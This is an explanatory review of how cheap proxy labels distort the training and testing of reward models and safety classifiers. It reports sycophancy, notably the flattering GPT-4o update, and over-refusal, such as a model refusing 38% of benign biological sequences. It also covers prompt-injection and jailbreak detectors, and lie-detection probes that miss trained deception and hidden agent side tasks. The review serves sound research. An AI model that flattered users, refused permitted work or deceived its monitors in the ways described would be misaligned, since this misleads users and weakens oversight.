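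Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them, usually before they know whether the advice worked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a thumbs-down as a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong, but adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A language model can compare any two answers, so its labels need not be limited to unusual pairs. Its choices also match people's about as often as people's choices match one another's. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the students agreed with one another at similar rates. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three annotators on 60.5% of pairs, while another person did so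 on 62.7%.

Labelers with similar rates of agreement can make different kinds of errors. Different people's quirks tend to cancel out, but a language model can make the same mistake on every pair, such as favoring the longer answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, to test language models as judges. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes. GPT-4o matched 68% overall, but only 53% on pairs where the user had preferred the shorter answer. With one of two prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 65% overall and 45% on those pairs. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because longer answers are often better and these pairs are the exceptions, but 45% is worse than guessing. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may rely less on length.

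The proxy that takes the least work is model size, because it requires no judgement of the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had two models answer each prompt and labelled the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o's judgements matched 80.5% of these labels. The rule can label answers to any prompt, but the preferred answers all come from one model and the rejected answers from the other. A reward model could therefore score well on held-out pairs by recognising the larger model's style, just as the fake-news classifiers recognised Reuters.

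### What would show a gap

For a reward model, the accuracy gap is how often it agrees with the proxy on held-out pairs, minus how often it agrees with careful human judgements on pairs from general use. Measuring the second rate requires a random sample of users' prompts, with answers from the chatbots that the reward model will score.

Most studies report accuracy on either proxy-labeled data or general data, but not both. On the Stanford dataset, a reward model trained on Reddit votes matches 72% to 73% of the held-out votes overall, and between 65% and 80% on individual forums. Accuracy is reportedly poor when the training and test forums cover unrelated subjects, which suggests that it would also be lower on general data, but the size of that drop wasn't measured.

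Sometimes the proxy is also used as the test. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) scored chatbots on four Reddit forums with a reward model trained partly on Reddit votes. That model agrees with the votes only 72% of the time. A higher score shows that a chatbot has become better at writing answers that the model predicts people will vote for, but careful readers might not think the answers have improved.

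Disagreement among people limits how high the second figure can be. Suppose that two people who must choose between two answers agree on a share g of pairs. A program that always picked the answer most people prefer would match a single person at most this often:

ceiling = 0.5 + √((g − 0.5)/2)

Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a collection of comparisons for testing reward models, agreed on 70% of the pairs they judged for helpfulness. The ceiling on a reward model's agreement with individual annotators is then 82%, so a model that matched them 75% of the time would be only 7 points below the ceiling. If that model scored 90% on a proxy test, at least 8 points of the 15-point gap would come from human disagreement. Using the majority vote of several careful judges raises the ceiling. In *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.7% with individual students to 68.6% with the majority of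 three.

Dropping the pairs on which people disagree can raise the ceiling further, but it selects easy cases. *RMB* kept only unanimous pairs for a "golden set", on which AI judges matched people 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the method and the task. These figures don't apply to all pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset carefully labelled by people, also left out pairs without a clear winner. Leaving such pairs out makes sense for training, where they add noise, but a test set should include them.

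### Reward models on new kinds of prompts

*DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% | 88% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 66% | 72% |
| General | 376 | 60% | 74% |
| Coding | 195 | 57% | 74% |

The public model's result on coding has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Human disagreement can't explain the low score, because the other model reached 74% on the same pairs. A single accuracy figure for the public model would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on any one kind of prompt. The comparison doesn't include either model's score on its own training source, so it can't show whether either model is less accurate on other data.

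Frick and colleagues built a second test from benchmarks with checkable answers, in which every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Picking the longer answer matched 60% of users' votes, but on this test it selected the correct answer 46% of the time on average, and only 31% of the time in coding. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would look useful when scored against votes but would be a harmful guide to working code.

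Real reward models did not show the same drop. The best one matched 67% of the votes and picked the correct answer 69% of the time, so training on preferences can produce a model that measures more than length. The two tests use different prompts and measure different properties (a correct answer can still be unclear or unhelpful), so the similar scores do not prove that the gap is zero.

### Does a higher score lead to a better chatbot?

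Developers choose reward models by their benchmark scores, hoping that a better score will lead to a better chatbot. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one acceptable answer out of four. To label the answers, programs checked whether they followed precise instructions and people checked all the mathematics, but the factuality labels are verdicts that two language models agreed on.

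The benchmark predicted well how reward models would perform in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates. It was much less useful for reinforcement learning. In experiments with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the chatbot or trained on different prompts.

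The contrast makes sense, because best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers the chatbot would already have written. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot in whatever way raises its score, so it can end up writing answers unlike any that the labels covered. Best-of-N sampling can also go wrong when there are many candidates, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. In Frick and colleagues' coding test, many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates rose.

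In the most direct experiment, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label answers to the same 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels and put the copies on Chatbot Arena. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

| Reward model | Agreement with earlier votes | Picks the correct answer | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
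|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

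The best version scored 38 points above the original chatbot, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with it. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect.

Agreement with earlier votes was the best predictor of the final scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. With only nine chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and types of prompt before choosing this one, which makes a high figure more likely. The earlier votes and the final scores both come from quick votes on the same site. If voters favor long or flattering answers, a reward model that does the same will predict the final scores well, and the experiment will not reveal the problem.

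Scores on the original RewardBench test correlated negatively with the results. However, the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and correlations within such a narrow range are unreliable. The result is a reason not to choose among the top-scoring models by RewardBench score, but it doesn't show that a low score is better.

Average preferences also hide differences between people. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for different preferences, and the best model picked the right answer only 49% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examined whether benchmarks of individual taste rank reward models in the same order as their results in use. The rank correlation for its own benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and two older benchmarks reached at most 0.14.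 These correlations are too weak for a developer to safely choose a reward model using any of the three benchmarks.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

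The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, but none of these evaluations measured flattery. The new model also seemed popular in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, those clicks encourage flattery in training and make it look like an improvement in the trial. Training and the trial share this error, so a larger trial would have repeated it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

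The case suggests an accuracy gap, but OpenAI published no figures for how often clicks and careful judgements disagreed. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured what ordinary raters miss. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, the model more often endorsed the writer's view of events and less often suggested another way of seeing them. As a therapist, it did the opposite. Yet lay raters found the three versions similarly helpful and desirable.

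When two clinically trained annotators agreed that a response contained the endorsement, the majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time. Two language models given detailed definitions agreed substantially with the trained annotators. On a specific question like this one, a language model may label responses better than an untrained person.

This study measures errors in lay judgement, not the accuracy of a reward model trained on those judgements. If raters like both versions equally, their preferences provide no training signal to reduce or increase endorsement. Chi and colleagues also looked only at the first reply and did not follow what happened to the writers. Agreeing with someone who has been wronged may also be the right response.

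### Weak labels that trained good models

Cheap preference labels can still train good chatbots. Geng and colleagues started with an open model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the 271,000 prompts that its developers had used for preference training. The developers had collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

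| Training | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 |
| Original preference data, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Small models' answers, labelled by model size | 63.4 |
| Small models' answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, so the trained model scored well above both models whose answers it learned from. Replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's labels, which reversed about a fifth of them, made almost no difference. The method also worked on another open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it scored about the same as training on the original data (55.0 against 54.8).

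This is strong evidence because the final scoring did not use the labelling rule. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. But the experiment compared a very cheap proxy with a more expensive one, and included no careful human labels. Training also made the starting model worse when answers from a 72-billion-parameter model were paired with answers from models of 32 or 14 billion, even though the larger model's answers were better on average. Geng and colleagues suspect that this training made the model less likely to produce either answer in a pair, even though both were better than its own.

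They attribute their results to the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. In a small experiment, they trained a model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the other had two. The model had used 5.9 headings per answer before training, so imitating the preferred answers should have lowered that number. Instead, it rose to 81.1, and when they reversed the labels, it fell to 1.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and moved outside the range of the examples.

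The same experiment shows the danger of proxy labels. Readers don't want 81 headings in an answer, and the labels would have worked just as well if the answers had differed in length or flattery instead.

Weak-to-strong training gives similar evidence. In this method, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a small model learns from gold labels and then labels new examples for a larger one. It was meant to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of question-answering datasets:

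| Task | Supervisor | Student trained on its labels | Same student trained on gold labels | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| Questions about a passage | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| Everyday reasoning | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |

The student outperformed its supervisor on every task, which it could not have done by copying the supervisor's labels. But on two of the three tasks, it achieved less than a quarter of the improvement that gold labels would have given. Lang and colleagues did better by using the student's own answers when they were likely to be right, which raised accuracy on the science questions to 83.3%. Their method needed gold labels from another dataset to estimate when the student was likely to be right.

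Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied weak-to-strong training to reward models. They used six preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, and tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two of the same kind. On its own dataset, the student was on average 1.0 point less accurate than a model of the same size trained on gold labels, but on the other datasets it was 6.4 points less accurate.

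Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 would have remained even if the student had learned from gold labels on its own dataset. In this experiment, the change of dataset mattered more than four times as much as the quality of the labels. The datasets also differ in who judged the answers and by what standards. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, for example. Some of the 5.2 points may reflect those differences rather than harder prompts.

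With the simplest training method, students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on new datasets, although the study's title suggests that such gains disappear on new data. Their average lead was 2.4 points on the new datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the dataset they were trained on. The students learned something from weak labels that transferred, though training on the target dataset would have helped more.

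### Why the same labels make a poor test

With enough pairs, a reward model can learn the right order from labels that are often wrong, because random errors can cancel out. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and a proxy reverses 30% of the judges' labels at random. A then wins 66% of the proxy labels (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7, but A still scores higher.

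Adding more pairs does not make up for wrong labels in a test set in the same way. If 30% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will score about 70%, however many pairs the test has.

A strong model may also already be able to tell good answers from bad ones, so that the labels only have to point it towards that distinction. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Even if both teachers are less accurate than the student, the difference between them points towards the truth on average, and in problems with many features their mistakes rarely line up with the student's. The student then usually improves, provided that training stops before it starts to learn the teachers' errors.

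Testing the student against the supervisor's labels would hide that improvement. On Lang and colleagues' science questions, the supervisor was right 64.7% of the time and the student 77.9%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58% of the questions. Even if the supervisor made every error the student made, they would agree on at most 87%. An exact copy of the supervisor would score 100% and so rank above the more accurate student.

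Systematic errors in proxy labels, such as a preference for flattery, do not cancel out in training, and a test labelled by the same proxy counts them as correct. Proxy labels are therefore safest when they are used for training and careful judgements are kept for the test, where they can also correct an AI judge. Some of the test pairs should be answers the chatbot gives after training, because a reward model that was accurate on the old answers may be wrong about the new ones.

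## Safety labels from cheap proxies

A safety classifier makes a decision about a single text, such as whether a request to a chatbot is an attack, whether a tweet is abusive or whether a language model's reply is a lie. Attacks, abuse and lies are rare in ordinary data, so developers use proxies to find or label them:

| Proxy | What it stands in for | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset a prompt came from | An attack or a harmless request | Format and style give away the label |
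| A keyword search | Abuse | Finds rude posts that abuse nobody, misses abuse in ordinary words |
| A refusal phrase in a chatbot's reply | A harmful request | Chatbots also refuse harmless requests |
| A language model's verdict | Any of these | The verdict depends on how the question is worded |
| An instruction to lie | A lie | The classifier may detect the instruction instead |

Labelling a request as harmful because the reply contains a refusal phrase assumes that the phrase marks a real refusal and that the chatbot refused because the request was harmful. The first assumption often holds. In an audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), 63 of 67 replies that a filter had flagged for such phrases were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase came in the middle of a long, substantive answer. The second assumption is less reliable. *BioFirewall* (2026) had language models screen biological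 sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. If half of the sequences were toxins, 69% of Sonnet 5's refusals and 92% of Opus 4.8's would be for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences, so labelling by its refusals would have missed every toxin.

A model's labels can vary just as much depending on the prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to spot malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents. With one prompt, it caught 11% of them and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. With another, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

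### When the source gives away the label

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two very similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign prompts, such as emails from the energy company Enron.

In this collection, the dataset a prompt came from often determines its label. The published counts imply that a program could be right about 90% of the time by recognising the dataset and guessing its more common label. Fomin trained a classifier to recognise the dataset, and it was 96.6% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

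Fomin's attack detectors were probes, which are small classifiers whose input is a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. Fomin tested them with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset supplied both training and test prompts. Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training a probe on all the datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

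| Language model the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on left-out datasets | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs for the last model imply a gap nearer 17 points.)

Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy dataset by dataset. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

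| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when the dataset is in training | Accuracy when it is left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could easily be chance. The largest gap is in jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so the problem is not confined to datasets with a single class. A badly placed threshold does not explain that gap, since choosing the best one would have improved F1 by less than a point.

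Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in AUC, because both kinds of test used the same prompts with the same labels. The tests differed in whether the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source. Labels could still contribute, because each dataset defines attacks differently and a probe can learn a dataset's definition only by training on it. Fomin did not relabel any prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The AUC for left-out datasets also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which could exaggerate the fall if those scores are not comparable.

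### Looking for shortcuts

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as role-play or talk of explosives. Fomin trained a classifier on the features and then checked how much each one's weight, w, depended on any single dataset:

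retention = the lowest value of (w with one dataset left out ÷ w with all datasets)

If removing one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.6, the feature's retention is 30%. Fomin counted features with retention below 50% as shortcuts. By this test, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

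Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out. Comparing how often it was active in each class would not have revealed that it was a shortcut.

However, deleting all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average AUC on left-out datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The evidence that the probes rely on something specific to each dataset is strong, but it comes mainly from the leave-one-out results, not from the list of features.

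Fomin also tried seven remedies. Four changed how much each dataset, attack type or class counted in training, and none of these improved accuracy on left-out datasets. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if a second network can predict which dataset a prompt came from, added 0.4 points but gave unstable results. Deleting Gemma's 22 shortcut features added 0.7 points.

The seventh remedy removed the 16 directions in Llama's internal activity that best identified the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of hidden instructions and fell by 34 on another. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and better versions might improve accuracy more.

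This is a workshop paper by a single author at a company with a commercial interest in the subject, although the datasets are public and Fomin released the code. When Fomin left out both datasets of plainly harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, so testing on one left-out dataset can overstate how well a classifier generalizes if a similar dataset remains in training. The left-out datasets are also all benchmarks, and ordinary traffic could differ from all 17.

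### Abuse found by keyword

People usually label the posts in abuse datasets, but researchers often use keyword searches as a proxy for abuse when selecting which posts to have labelled.

According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), searching for hateful words and contentious topics is attractive because it quickly produces a high concentration of toxic posts. An alternative is to start with a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets, all of which had a far higher share of offensive or abusive posts than social media in general. Keyword searches were better at finding bad language than abuse, so the more a dataset relied on them, the smaller its abusive class was compared with its merely offensive one.

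In 2019, Michael Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets, three from each collection method, using a list of abusive words to separate explicit abuse from implicit abuse such as stereotypes. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) summarises their finding that classifiers trained on explicit abuse and less biased samples did well on similar datasets, while those trained on datasets with implicit abuse and heavily biased samples learned features that usually did not work elsewhere. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it examined and suggested that over-sampling abuse may cause false positives.

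*NaijaHate* (2024) measured the effect on a representative sample of Nigerian tweets. Hateful posts made up 0.16% of the sample, compared with 31% of the posts in English hate-speech datasets. Average precision on the sample was 34%.

A lower class share explains only part of the fall that Tonneau and colleagues found on random tweets, because the size of the fall varied so much between languages. They tested the Perspective API, a widely used system for detecting toxic language, on both kinds of data:

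| Language | Average precision on academic datasets | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% |
| German | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | 66% | 11% |
| English | 59% | 10% |

French tweets may have been easier to classify because they contained less language that was offensive but not hateful, which the classifier could mistake for hate. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French, but 19 times as common in Portuguese. The exact figures are uncertain because each sample contained so few hateful tweets, but the difference between French and English is large.

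The academic datasets also emphasised different victims from those in the random samples. Up to 66% of the hate in the random samples targeted political groups, with the highest share in German. A search for racial or sexist slurs would miss one of the researchers' examples, which calls the Greens vermin. Other errors were false positives, such as when a classifier gave a high score to a tweet that only quoted someone else's hateful remark.

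### Lies told on instruction

Researchers can't rely on language models to lie when they need examples, so they instruct them to. A script tells a model to deceive, asks a question that the model normally answers correctly, and labels a wrong answer as a lie. This takes little effort and avoids mistaking ignorance for dishonesty. But the instruction itself may affect the model's internal activity, and a probe trained on these labels can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

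Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on instructed lies from four language models. The lies came from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which contains several kinds of lie. With the most training data and the fullest access to the models' internal activity, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds.

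The loss in accuracy depended on the type of lie. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was smallest (18 points) in a game where the model misdescribed itself, sometimes under instruction. It was largest (49 points) when the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure not to cause harm, and accuracy there was no better than chance.

Some of those multiple-choice labels may be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model check the Llama examples. The model disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would still have an AUC of about 0.77 on these labels. Label errors could therefore account for much of the 49-point loss, but not all of it.

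Beyond about 560 training examples, the probes kept improving on instructed lies but usually got slightly worse on the other kinds. A developer who used the proxy test score to decide how much data to collect would have collected too much, as with Roller and Stevenson's "may treat" system.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether probes follow the prompt. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant says. At first, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the lies. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. Four of the probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B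 show how the results varied:

| Probe's training data | AUC with different prompts | AUC with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and instructed false replies | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| True and false statements, some of them after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 |

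The first two probes dropped below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The third had trained on pairs with identical prompts, so it could not have learned to use the prompt as a shortcut. The researchers designed the fourth probe themselves and included in its data both right and wrong answers after each instruction to answer wrongly. Since obeying the instruction meant answering falsely, the probe had to distinguish truth from obedience.

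The third probe had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. Its AUC was only 0.03 on another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The fourth probe scored 1.00 on that test, but its training data resembled the test, so its result on the role-play answers is more impressive.

It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. If it isn't, a probe that doesn't flag its false statements has made no mistake. But that does not explain why probes would rank the true answers as more dishonest than the false ones.

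*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Using a single probe for all types of deception raised AUC by only 0.03. Choosing a separate probe for each type could have raised it by 0.11, but that figure comes from selecting the probes after seeing the results.

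### Lies without an instruction

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman, chose their words accordingly and denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies correctly cleared, for which guessing would give 50%. The detectors' median score was between 81% and 85% on lies induced by a prompt, but between 50% and 65% on the trained lies.

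Their AUCs fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75, so part of the loss came from thresholds that no longer suited the new cases. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies for which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The researchers also gave an ordinary model the gender secret through a prompt, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions still did no better than guessing, so this kind of lie differed from the probe's training examples even when the model had no special training. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was 85% accurate on the prompted model, so its lower accuracy on the specially trained models seems to come from their training.

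Replacing instructed lies with more natural ones does not necessarily help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, many involving models that contradicted themselves under pressure. They trained Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but the AUC on the other types was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

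The labels in that study were uncertain as well. The researchers first labelled lies by simple signals, such as whether an answer changed after the user expressed an opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the examples and changed about 25% of the labels. In samples of five or ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a larger model with no special training, identified its own lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is encouraging, but the high score may be partly due to the two models making the same mistakes.

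### A detector that held up

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much more success with automatic labels. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, mostly by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing conversations. A script then supplied the answer. If the earlier reply was false, "yes" is a lie and "no" is honest, and if it was true, the labels are reversed.

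With this design, a probe can't get the label from the word "yes" or "no" alone, or from the dishonesty of the earlier reply alone. It has to compare the two. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Fewer than 1% of the labels differed from Claude Fable 5's verdicts.

The probes were tested on AI agents carrying out simulated computing tasks, some with a hidden side task the user had not asked for. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, slightly higher than those of the best language models that read the agents' actions. In another test, two models used identical words to deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. With a threshold set on other data, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

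These results show that proxy labels can train a detector that works on new kinds of cases, but not how well it would work in ordinary use, because the tasks were artificial and a language model labelled the agents' actions. The agents with a side task had also been told to pursue it, so a probe might detect that instruction rather than the pursuit itself. The researchers reduced this risk by counting the steps before an agent began its side task as negatives, so a probe that detected only the instruction could not get a perfect score.

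Accuracy on the agents' tasks rose as Hollinsworth and colleagues added training data of all 28 kinds, whereas Goyal and colleagues had added more of a single kind. Variety in the training data could plausibly explain the difference, but Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from mixing more datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger language models and more elaborate probes, so the cause remains unclear.

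### False alarms on ordinary text

A classifier with a very high AUC can still miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the falsified statements when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral messages, and 19% when the threshold flagged 1%. Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also overstate detection. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a well-known deception probe that had reportedly caught 96% of lies in a role-play test with 1% false alarms. After they corrected how its threshold was calculated, it caught 73%.

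Fomin's figures show the same trade-off on left-out datasets:

| Type of attack | Detected with 6.8% false alarms | Detected with 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to override a chatbot's safety rules) | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | 99.2% | 24.3% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79.2% | 11.5% |

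On a million harmless prompts, the first setting would produce 68,000 false alarms and the second 4,000. At the stricter setting, the commercial-style filter PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of the hidden instructions, well above the probe's rate. Fomin says in the summary that the probe leads on this type of attack at matched false-alarm rates. It does lead the other systems in the comparison, but not PromptGuard 2.

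An average false-alarm rate also hides large differences between kinds of harmless text. At the looser setting, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of the Enron emails. When trained on other Enron emails, it flagged only 0.8%. A company screening its email with such a probe could get about 20 times as many false alarms as the usual test predicted.

Of the data in these studies, random tweets most resemble ordinary traffic, and every hate-speech classifier that Tonneau and colleagues examined did poorly on them. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. The best F1 was 47%, for India.

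Filters on a live chatbot can do better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports classifiers that refused only an insignificant amount of user traffic. Results were worse on specialised chemistry questions, with false alarms on 1.5% of an easier set and 26% of a harder one. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms. If few users ask advanced chemistry questions, a filter with a low overall refusal rate could still often block those who do.
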